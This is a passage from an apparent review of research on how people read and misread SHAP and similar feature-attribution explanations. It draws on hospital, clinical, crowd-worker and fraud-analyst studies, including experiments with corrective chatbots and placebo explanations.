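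Larger samples are needed to estimate how common such errors are. Four of 11 data scientists noticed the false ages. Even if the 11 were a random sample of the profession, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 69%, and they all worked at one company. Talking through a task may also make people more careful than they would be alone. Naqvi and colleagues saw novices get better at reading the complex plots during the session, and suggest that thinking aloud may have contributed.

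Observation can't show that the explanations caused the errors either, because everyone in these sessions had explanations. The data scientists who missed the spike at 38 might have missed it in a plain table too. Testing this requires a comparison group, which a controlled experiment in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included. Practitioners with SHAP charts answered 42% of questions correctly, while those without explanation tools answered 59% correctly but spent about four times as long.

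### Six months of use in a hospital

Notebook sessions last about an hour, and participants know that someone is watching. Records from a working system show whether people look at explanations without being asked. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides such records for 156 nurses in eight departments of a Taiwanese teaching hospital, who used a scheduling system for six months in 2023. A random forest predicts each nurse's capacity for work from 18 inputs, including fatigue, experience and recent overtime, and SHAP explains this prediction. A separate program then assigns the shifts.

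All 156 nurses had an hour of training that covered how to interpret SHAP. After that, 82 of them viewed the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. The other 74 did not, even though the schedule determined which nights and weekends they worked.

Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were more satisfied with the system (r = 0.456). Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look at the explanations. Comfort with software might also explain the correlation, if it leads nurses both to look more often and to like the system more. Shia and colleagues did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations, which they list as a limitation.

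In the survey, 122 nurses said SHAP explanations had helped them understand their shift assignments, but at least 40 of them did not view the explanations regularly. They may have looked occasionally, or a manager may have shown them a chart.

The charts may also not explain an assignment well. Suppose a nurse has to work on Saturday night because nobody else with the right qualification is free. The chart would show how fatigue and experience affected the nurse's capacity score, but the scheduling program's rules would be the reason for the shift. One hundred nurses nevertheless said the explanations had helped them find ways to improve their scheduling priority. To do that reliably, they would need to know how changing their inputs would affect the schedule. A SHAP value doesn't show how such a change would affect even the capacity score.

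Managers also used the charts to answer staff who questioned their shifts. One told the interviewers that a SHAP explanation was available for anyone who did so, and that complaints about unfair schedules had fallen. The complaints may have fallen because the schedules had improved. Novice nurses made up 27% of the staff but worked 42% of the night shifts before the system arrived, and 27% afterwards. Even if the charts did help reduce complaints, they didn't have to be faithful or well understood to do so, and a placebo chart might have had the same effect.

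### From data scientists to domain experts

Unlike doctors, the data scientists in the notebook studies knew the method better than the subject. The results on reading charts probably apply to doctors too, and may even overstate how well doctors would do. If few people with machine-learning experience can describe the axis of a SHAP plot after a tutorial, a cardiologist without that experience is unlikely to do better without training.

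Domain knowledge should be more useful for noticing faults. The doctors who knew what a scopolamine patch is for could spot a problem that most data scientists would have missed. But most participants didn't question a jump in income at exactly age 38, which should seem odd even without specialist knowledge. People also used what they knew to justify the charts. One survey participant explained that widowed people earn more because they tend to inherit assets. A doctor can think of much better explanations than that for almost any pattern in a patient's data, which may make a fault harder to notice.

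Clinicians also usually see less of the model. The spike at 38 was visible in a plot of many people, but a doctor who sees the chart for a single 38-year-old patient would find a long bar for age and have nothing to compare it with. Clinicians may also look only briefly. When Bergomi and colleagues had two clinicians think aloud, each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on the small decision trees from AraucanaXAI. SHAP could be easy to read, or the clinicians could have skimmed it, and two people are too few to tell which.

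In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues observed 24 intensive-care clinicians thinking aloud as they chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for four patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The advice came from a model that sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each. The researchers trained boosted tree ensembles to predict which group a patient belonged to, and used SHAP to explain their predictions. The SHAP chart therefore helped explain why a patient was in a particular group, but not why that group should get the recommended treatment.

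The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than as text alone. But they all saw the text version first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the system. The charts did not appear to change how often clinicians agreed with the advice.

The clinicians' comments were more informative than the agreement rate. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, some accepted part of it in every case, and others either accepted or overrode it as a whole. Another group followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. The data scientists had no equivalent because their task was to judge a model, whereas a clinician can use part of a recommendation without deciding whether the model is any good.

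Some researchers have watched domain experts at work before designing any explanation, to find out what the experts need. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent two days with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The screeners worked in teams and took five to ten minutes per case. They spent much of that time listing the factors that made abuse more or less likely and weighing them against each other. A feature attribution fits this routine well, and Zytek and colleagues concluded that the most useful of their five displays was the one showing how each factor contributed to a case's risk score, which came from a linear regression with 461 features. However, a screener who is used to discussing risk factors may misread a positive contribution to the score as a danger to the child.

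*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. Its developers left explanations out of the early prototypes to see what clinicians would ask for. The clinicians pointed at the screen and compared what the system had detected with what they could see in the child's movements, rather than asking, as the developers had expected, for technical explanations of how the system worked. This let them check the output without understanding the model, which the data scientists couldn't do with rows of census data.

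## Experiments on whether readers understand attributions

Observing people at work shows how they misread explanations, but measuring how often they do so requires a test with known answers. Researchers can ask people how well they feel they understand a model, quiz them on what the explanation implies, or have them predict the model's output, a task called forward simulation. Felt understanding is the easiest to measure and the least reliable. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were laypeople, mostly crowd workers, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to doctors or fraud analysts.

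### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Their participants rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then tried to explain them or answer questions about them, and lowered their ratings afterwards. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart lists the features behind a prediction with a number for each, but it doesn't show how they interact, so it could easily produce the same illusion.

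Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether readers understand attributions, using a random forest that estimated the risk of a missed loan payment from seven facts about a borrower. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red cells marked values that raised the estimate relative to the average of 32%, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and hovering over a cell showed its SHAP value. Participants could also sort the table, load other requests, and invent a borrower to see what the model would predict. Forty people from a university mailing list did the study with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI.

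Participants rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant they could name the inputs, a 4 meant they knew which inputs mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how the inputs interacted.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator (40) | Alone (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
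| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP values made the crowd workers feel that they understood the model better. Taking the test didn't change that feeling much, but seeing the results lowered their average rating of their understanding by a point, to below its level before they saw any explanation. In the moderated group, writing down how the model worked was enough to lower the ratings. The same exercise didn't significantly lower the crowd workers' ratings, perhaps because they put less effort into it. They spent an average of 6.7 minutes on it, compared with 10.9 in the moderated group.

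The test had eight questions. Six were forward simulation, in which participants chose one of five ranges for a new borrower's risk, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. After exploring the explanations, the moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, about one more than guessing would give. The crowd workers were more confident in their answers than the moderated group, despite scoring slightly lower.

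This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence that SHAP caused them to. Everyone saw SHAP values before the test, so it is unclear whether people would have scored better or worse without them. The drop in confidence at the end may also have little to do with explanations, because almost anyone would lose confidence after learning that they got three questions out of eight right.

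Six participants in the moderated group thought aloud, and their comments suggest why the test was hard. They understood the explanation for each borrower but struggled to tell how far it applied to others. Some remembered a striking pattern, such as high risk among self-employed people in rural areas, but missed that gender also played a part. Others expected each input to push the risk steadily in one direction and called the model illogical when it didn't. Because an input's SHAP value also depends on the other inputs, a rule built from a few memorable cases will often fail on a new one.

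### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Quizzes can show whether a reader misread what an explanation states, or read it correctly and then inferred something it leaves open. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error with 200 British crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explained model was either a logistic regression or a small decision tree that classified people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. Both models are simple enough for the explanations to be perfectly faithful, so any false belief had to come from the reader.

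Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model, calculated from the model's coefficients or the tree's splits. It looked much like a global SHAP chart, though it didn't use SHAP values. Another was a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction changes as two features vary. The other two were a counterfactual and the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree.

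For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart was paired with the statement that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. This was impossible to infer because the bars show how much each feature matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

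| Explanation | Correct on what it states | Correct on what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so people generally did worse than chance on questions the explanations didn't give enough information to answer. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who correctly said that none was possible.

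Xuan and colleagues found that the two explanations people read best, the decision surface and the bar chart, led to significantly more unsupported conclusions than the counterfactual. They conclude that the clearest explanations mislead the most. But neither of the two differed significantly from the model itself, so the pattern depends largely on how well people did with counterfactuals. There was also no sign that good readers were easier to mislead, since people who did better on the stated information did about as well as everyone else on information that was not stated.

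The choice of statements probably matters too. Many people have heard that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, so they could have called that statement true without using the chart. The statement may also have been true of the model, so believing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the scoring didn't separate unsupported inferences from false beliefs. Participants may also have seen "cannot infer" as giving up. They chose it 1.9 times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer four times.

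### Correcting misreadings

A natural remedy is to supply the missing information. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tried this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The explained model was a small neural network that used six facts about an applicant to score a request for a higher credit-card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time:

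- a chart of SHAP values
- a counterfactual, listing the smallest changes that would lead to a better score
- individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how this applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed

After each explanation, the interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. A reader can answer only the first two questions from SHAP values. All nine participants read the SHAP chart correctly for those two. But four also used it to say what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to say what the applicant should change. One reasoned that the features with negative bars must have low values, so the applicant should increase them.

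This participant misread a SHAP value as a slope. To get from a negative bar to advice, the participant had to assume that the feature's value was low and that a higher one would be better. The chart supports neither assumption, but both seem natural to someone who doesn't know how it was made. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because readers can't tell what follows from them without knowing details that the explanations leave out. The other two explanations had the same problem. All nine participants ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the ICE curves, which were not meant to show importance.

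The interviewers then put all three explanations on one screen, which together contained the answers to every question, but this didn't reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others as support. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another found the SHAP chart confusing and used the ICE curves for everything. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One participant read about SHAP values and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important ones.

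Extra explanations failed because they answered the question without telling participants that their earlier conclusion didn't follow, so participants had no reason to give it up. Similarly, research on teaching has found that students are more likely to abandon a misconception if a text names it, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative than if the text only gives the correct information.

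Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that does all of this. Suppose a doctor looking at the intensive-care patient's SHAP chart asked whether a lower lactate would reduce the estimated risk. A chatbot of this kind would reply that the chart can't show that, explain why, and then display an ICE curve for lactate. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software computes the explanations, so the language model doesn't generate the numbers.

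The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each participant saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. One group got the explanation with a short note about what it showed. A second group could question a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third had the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

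| Group | SHAP: answerable questions | SHAP: unanswerable questions | ICE: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot raised the share of unanswerable questions that participants recognised as unanswerable by 37 percentage points for SHAP and 44 for ICE. These are large effects for about seven minutes of conversation. Stating the limits accounted for about half of the gain, or somewhat less. Participants also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything.

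Some of the gain probably came from coaching participants on the kinds of questions in the test. The researchers had given the chatbot a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and most of the test questions were of the same kinds as the interview questions. Participants also took the test immediately, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The experiment had no group that received extra explanations without a statement of limits, so the evidence that extra explanations alone don't work still comes from nine interviews.

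All the questions were about the model's predictions, so the experiment did not test whether the chatbot could stop people from mistaking effects on the model's output for effects in the real world.

### Predicting a model from inaccurate explanations

All of this assumes that the explanation is accurate. Baer and colleagues controlled the accuracy of explanations to test how much it matters to readers. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, each with a coloured band marking the part that an AI had supposedly used to classify the line as A or B. A line was actually an A if a certain stretch of it had a peak, and a B if that stretch had a valley. The stretch was in a different place each time, and the rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the band to know where to look.

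For one group, the band covered the right stretch completely. For the other three, it was shifted sideways, leaving an overlap of 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. A real SHAP chart would make this task too easy, because adding the bars to the average output gives the prediction. The coloured band showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out the rule.

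| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% than at 100%, and the further reduction to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations stop being useful below some threshold between 70% and 100%. They may be right, but accuracy at 70% was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it could hardly have fallen further. The result at 85% was inconclusive. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

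Perhaps more importantly, many participants failed even with a perfect explanation. Only 23 of the 51 in that group predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, and many of the others did no better than chance. Making an explanation more faithful can't help someone who doesn't know how to use it. When asked about the AI's rule, some participants described only the coloured band, as if the band were the answer.

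Of the 23 participants who predicted well, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have known the rule but described it badly, since abstract shapes are hard to put into words. Others may have learned a habit that worked on these lines without understanding why, and it would fail if the model or the data changed. People can therefore score well on forward simulation despite a misconception, so it is worth also asking them to explain their predictions.

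People's sense of understanding was again a poor guide to how well they understood. In the group with fully accurate explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, where people were practically guessing, 37% still agreed. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy when the explanation was perfect, and almost unrelated otherwise. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied in 2020 were similarly confident about charts that most people in the follow-up survey couldn't describe. This is a serious problem for satisfaction surveys, because ratings are least informative when the explanation is bad and developers most need the information.

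Wrong explanations can also leave people with false beliefs about the subject itself. Baer and colleagues summarise two such experiments. Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with an AI's help and found that incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't bird experts. Spitzer and colleagues used written explanations of architectural styles and found that incorrect ones made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later classified buildings on their own.

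The later errors are more worrying because a wrong answer given after the AI is gone more likely means that the person has learned something false, whereas one given while it is present may only reflect trust in it. Neither experiment used feature attributions, so it is uncertain how far this result applies to them. A wrong sentence about a building states a false rule outright, whereas a reader has to infer one from a misleading bar chart. Still, a junior doctor who sees hundreds of SHAP charts will probably form some ideas about which factors matter in a disease, and could keep those ideas after they stop using the software.

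### Plots and text

The plot itself might cause some misunderstandings. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots of the same kind of SHAP values. The values came from a boosted tree ensemble that predicted house prices in Boston. The 267 online participants each answered nine questions about each of two plots.

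Waterfall plots did no better than bar charts overall, even on questions about how the contributions add up, which waterfall plots are designed to show. Force plots did worse, mainly when people saw them first. Based on the paper's regression, a typical participant would answer basic questions, such as whether a feature was among the top three, correctly about 87% of the time with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. For questions about whether a feature had raised or lowered the price, the estimate for bar charts was only about 44%, which is surprisingly low because the direction of the bar shows the answer. The wording may be part of the reason, since two of the nine questions had unusually low scores.

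Collaris and colleagues then redesigned the waterfall and force plots and tested them on 279 more people. The new waterfall plot read from top to bottom, and the new force plot showed positive contributions on the right. Neither change improved accuracy much, though the force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller. With both samples combined, people who knew more about AI found the plots more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. A plain bar chart seems a sensible default, but changing the plot probably won't fix the larger problems.

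Text may affect how people feel about an explanation more than how well they understand it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, on members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature to a healthy baseline and records how far the risk falls. For one fictional patient with a 31.9% risk of cancer of the oesophagus or stomach, Occlusion-1 gave difficulty swallowing a score of 30.8 points and age 28.7. These scores add up to far more than the total risk, but each shows how the estimate would change if that feature were different, which people often wrongly expect SHAP to show.

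Participants felt they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. But when Rago and colleagues separated the formats, only the written version of Occlusion-1, not the chart version, scored higher than the SHAP chart. They suspect that people preferred text. That seems likely, but the study had no written version of SHAP, so it didn't test whether text would help SHAP as much. Another team added text to SHAP charts for surgeons, but that experiment is mainly relevant to clinicians' decisions.

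### What this leaves unknown about experts

The only practising professionals in these studies were 22 doctors, who took part in an experiment about trust. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared them with 22 computer science students. Participants classified an image themselves, then saw a heatmap that supposedly explained a neural network's prediction, along with a score for how faithful the heatmap was to the network. The score was always either very low or very high. They then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand and made up the scores, so they could pair both sensible and absurd heatmaps with high or low scores.

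One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where the doctors were the experts. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, where the students were the experts because the researchers had taught only them how to do it.

| Group | Gain in trust from a sensible heatmap (high / low faithfulness) | Gain in trust from a high faithfulness score (sensible / absurd heatmap) |
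|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 / 0 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |

Experts trusted a model much more if the heatmap highlighted the part of the image that they would have looked at themselves. Such a heatmap raised the doctors' trust by 1.11 points even when the score indicated that it had little to do with how the model worked, and so was no evidence in the model's favour. One doctor wrote that the heatmap mattered more than any such statistic. The students reacted the same way after a short lesson on butterflies, so the effect seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from anything specific to medicine.

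Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence is thin, because only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant (the 0.80 for doctors looking at butterflies). The result for experts is much more consistent, though the doctors may not have fully understood a score they had only just learned about.

There is reason to be cautious about using warnings to correct experts. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot worked by telling users what an explanation could not show, but those users were laypeople with few firm ideas about credit scoring. Doctors who see a chart that matches their own judgement may pay less attention to a warning about it.

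Otherwise, researchers can only guess how experts would do on these tests. Subject knowledge might protect them, as it seems to have protected the bird experts in Morrison and colleagues' experiment. But experts also have more knowledge they can use to fill gaps in an explanation. For example, the statement that a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk of diabetes would seem even more obviously true to a doctor, although the bar chart doesn't show whether it is.

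Giving doctors the same kind of quiz would help settle this, if the statements that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the chart included some that fit medical knowledge and some that contradict it. A doctor who answered "cannot tell" to both kinds would be reading the chart correctly. A doctor who accepted the statements that fit medical knowledge and rejected those that contradict it would be answering from that knowledge instead of the chart, and would probably do the same with a real patient's chart.

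## Fraud analysts at their own task: isolating the effect of the explanation

A quiz can show that people misread SHAP charts, but not whether the charts make their decisions better or worse. Fraud detection is a good field for testing the effect on decisions because the right answer is often known later, when the owner of a stolen card disputes the charge.

Two experiments tested explanations with the same three professional fraud analysts, who review purchases for an online retailer. A random forest gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). The analysts review the purchases in between, plus a few that the retailer's own rules flag. They look at the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history, then approve or decline the purchase. The model can't clearly classify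 most of the purchases they see, which makes it hard for the score and its explanation to help them.

### Adding information in stages

The first experiment, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), had three stages. The analysts judged 200 purchases from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. In the last stage they also saw an explanation of the score, with 300 purchases each for LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (Saabas's method for trees). Every explanation listed six features in the same format, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the purchases so that about half were fraudulent.

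| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Seeing the score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to no better than chance. Adding the explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy.

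Interpreting these results requires both of the first two stages. Without the data-only stage, SHAP would seem to raise accuracy from 51% to 60%, and the retailer might adopt it without learning that its analysts did at least as well with no model. Without the score-only stage, the comparison would be between 62% and 60%, and nobody could separate the effect of SHAP from the effect of the score. An often-cited experiment with anaesthetists has this second problem.

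Experts sometimes do better with explanations than with scores alone. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that domain experts in a manufacturing task did 7.7 percentage points better with explained predictions than with the same predictions unexplained. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

The differences in the fraud experiment are less certain than they appear in the table. The drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a lenient threshold. The rise from 51% to 60% with SHAP was not significant. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rise would run from about zero to 18 points.

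Part of the drop may also come from how the purchases were divided between the stages. The reported rates imply that 46% of purchases in the data-only stage were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score-only stage. The analysts approved most purchases in both stages, so a sample with more fraud would lower their accuracy even if they judged equally well. If half of each sample had been fraudulent, the same rates of catching fraud and declining legitimate purchases would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a drop about a third smaller than the one reported.

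### The real fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real job. They used 500 purchases per condition and kept the fraud rate at its real level of 15%. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

The fraud rate matters because experienced analysts expect their usual caseload. When shown only the data, they declined 25% of purchases in the first experiment and 22% in the second, although fraud was about three times as common in the first. Their low accuracy in the first experiment is therefore partly due to the sampling.

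The fraud rate can affect whether a tool seems to help. When the analysts declined a purchase using only the data, they were right 66% of the time in the first experiment and 31% in the second. If a new display only made them approve a few purchases they would otherwise have declined, their accuracy would probably fall in the first experiment and rise in the second.

### Counting the money

Accuracy is also a misleading measure when only 15% of purchases are fraudulent. Someone who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but would still be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than the analysts reached in any condition of the second experiment.

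Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, declined}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}} \alpha\, v}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v}$$

Here $v$ is the value of a purchase, and $\lambda = 3$ means a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. If the analyst declines a legitimate purchase, the retailer loses the sale with probability $\beta = 0.5$ and the customer's future purchases with probability $\delta = 0.1$. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs $\alpha = 3$ times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. The researchers based these figures on past transactions and conversations with the analysts.

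For a legitimate purchase of $100, the possible revenue is $400. Declining it costs $50 for the sale and $30 for the future, or $80 in all. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300.

Suppose two analysts each review 20 purchases of $100, of which three are fraudulent. The 17 legitimate purchases have a possible revenue of $6,800.

| | Legitimate purchases declined | Fraud approved | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
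|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 2 | 1 | 85% | $460 | 6.8% |
| Second analyst | 0 | 2 | 90% | $600 | 8.8% |

The second analyst is more accurate but costs the retailer more. Similarly, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the second experiment.

| Analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
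| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

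None of the differences in regret was significant, whichever set of costs the researchers used. The analysts were faster and more accurate with the score than with the data alone. Adding TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter made them significantly slower and no better. The three explanation methods did about equally well, as they had in Martin and colleagues' feature-alignment scores.

Neither experiment showed that explanations improve these analysts' decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues also call their conclusions drastically different from those of the first experiment. This is true of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second, but less true of the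 explanations.

Neither experiment rules out a useful improvement, though. The second had only about 75 fraudulent purchases per condition, and missed fraud accounts for most of the regret. Even if every purchase had the same value, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference in regret between two equally good conditions. Reducing regret from 8.9% to 6.9% would cut the retailer's losses from wrong decisions by over a fifth, and this experiment could have missed an effect of that size.

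The explanations could also have done some harm that the experiment did not detect. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 30% and 41% in the five conditions with an explanation, real or not. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between any real method and the score alone, but it is a little worrying that the rate was lower in all five conditions.

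The decision times include a penalty of ten minutes for each escalated purchase. Without it, the averages would be about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. Any list of six features seems to add roughly ten seconds, except perhaps LIME's, which added about four. Compared with the data alone, the score's time savings came mostly from fewer escalations rather than from faster reviews.

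### Placebo explanations

The conditions with random and irrelevant features are placebo explanations. The idea goes back to social psychology experiments by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) tested this idea on 30 people with a prototype food recommender and found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones.

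Researchers can't detect this effect with a control group that sees no explanations. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a proposal to use placebo explanations as the baseline instead, to offset people's general liking for explanations. A placebo also deals with the possibility that any extra display makes people pay more attention to the task, which is why *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) included an uninformative saliency map.

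In the fraud experiment, one placebo explanation showed six features chosen at random from the data. The other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4. The irrelevant features are the stricter control, because a randomly chosen feature may point the analyst to something useful.

The analysts said they were sure of their decision 27% of the time with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. With the placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the information lower with the placebos than with the data alone, although they still had all the data and the score. But their decisions were no worse. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, the same as with TreeSHAP. They also didn't escalate more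 purchases with the placebos, although people who feel they lack good information might be expected to.

The analysts' ratings reflected what the explanations contained, but did not indicate how well they decided. They rated LIME highest for confidence and information, although it had the highest regret. In the first experiment, the same three people had said LIME did less than the other methods to help them decide quickly. Jesus and colleagues suspected that LIME was too repetitive, since one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

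This makes results like the one in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) hard to interpret. Five professionals with experience in banking audit and compliance reviewed SHAP explanations of 20 transactions flagged by an isolation forest, a tree ensemble that detects unusual cases, and rated the explanations 4.3 out of 5. The fraud analysts might also have rated TreeSHAP highly, even though it didn't help them.

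The placebos in the fraud experiment had a weakness. Patients can't tell a medical placebo from the drug, but an analyst can see that the seconds on a timestamp are a poor reason to suspect fraud. A real explanation of a different case would be a better placebo. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this method to test explanations written by a language model. All participants saw SHAP values, and some also saw text about either the case in front of them or another case. They judged how large the model's error was, and were right 45.0% of the time without text, 47.9% with text about the same case and 45.8% with text about another case. These differences were far from significant. Both kinds of text seemed to raise confidence slightly, although the evidence was borderline for text about another case.

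### When a placebo changes the conclusion

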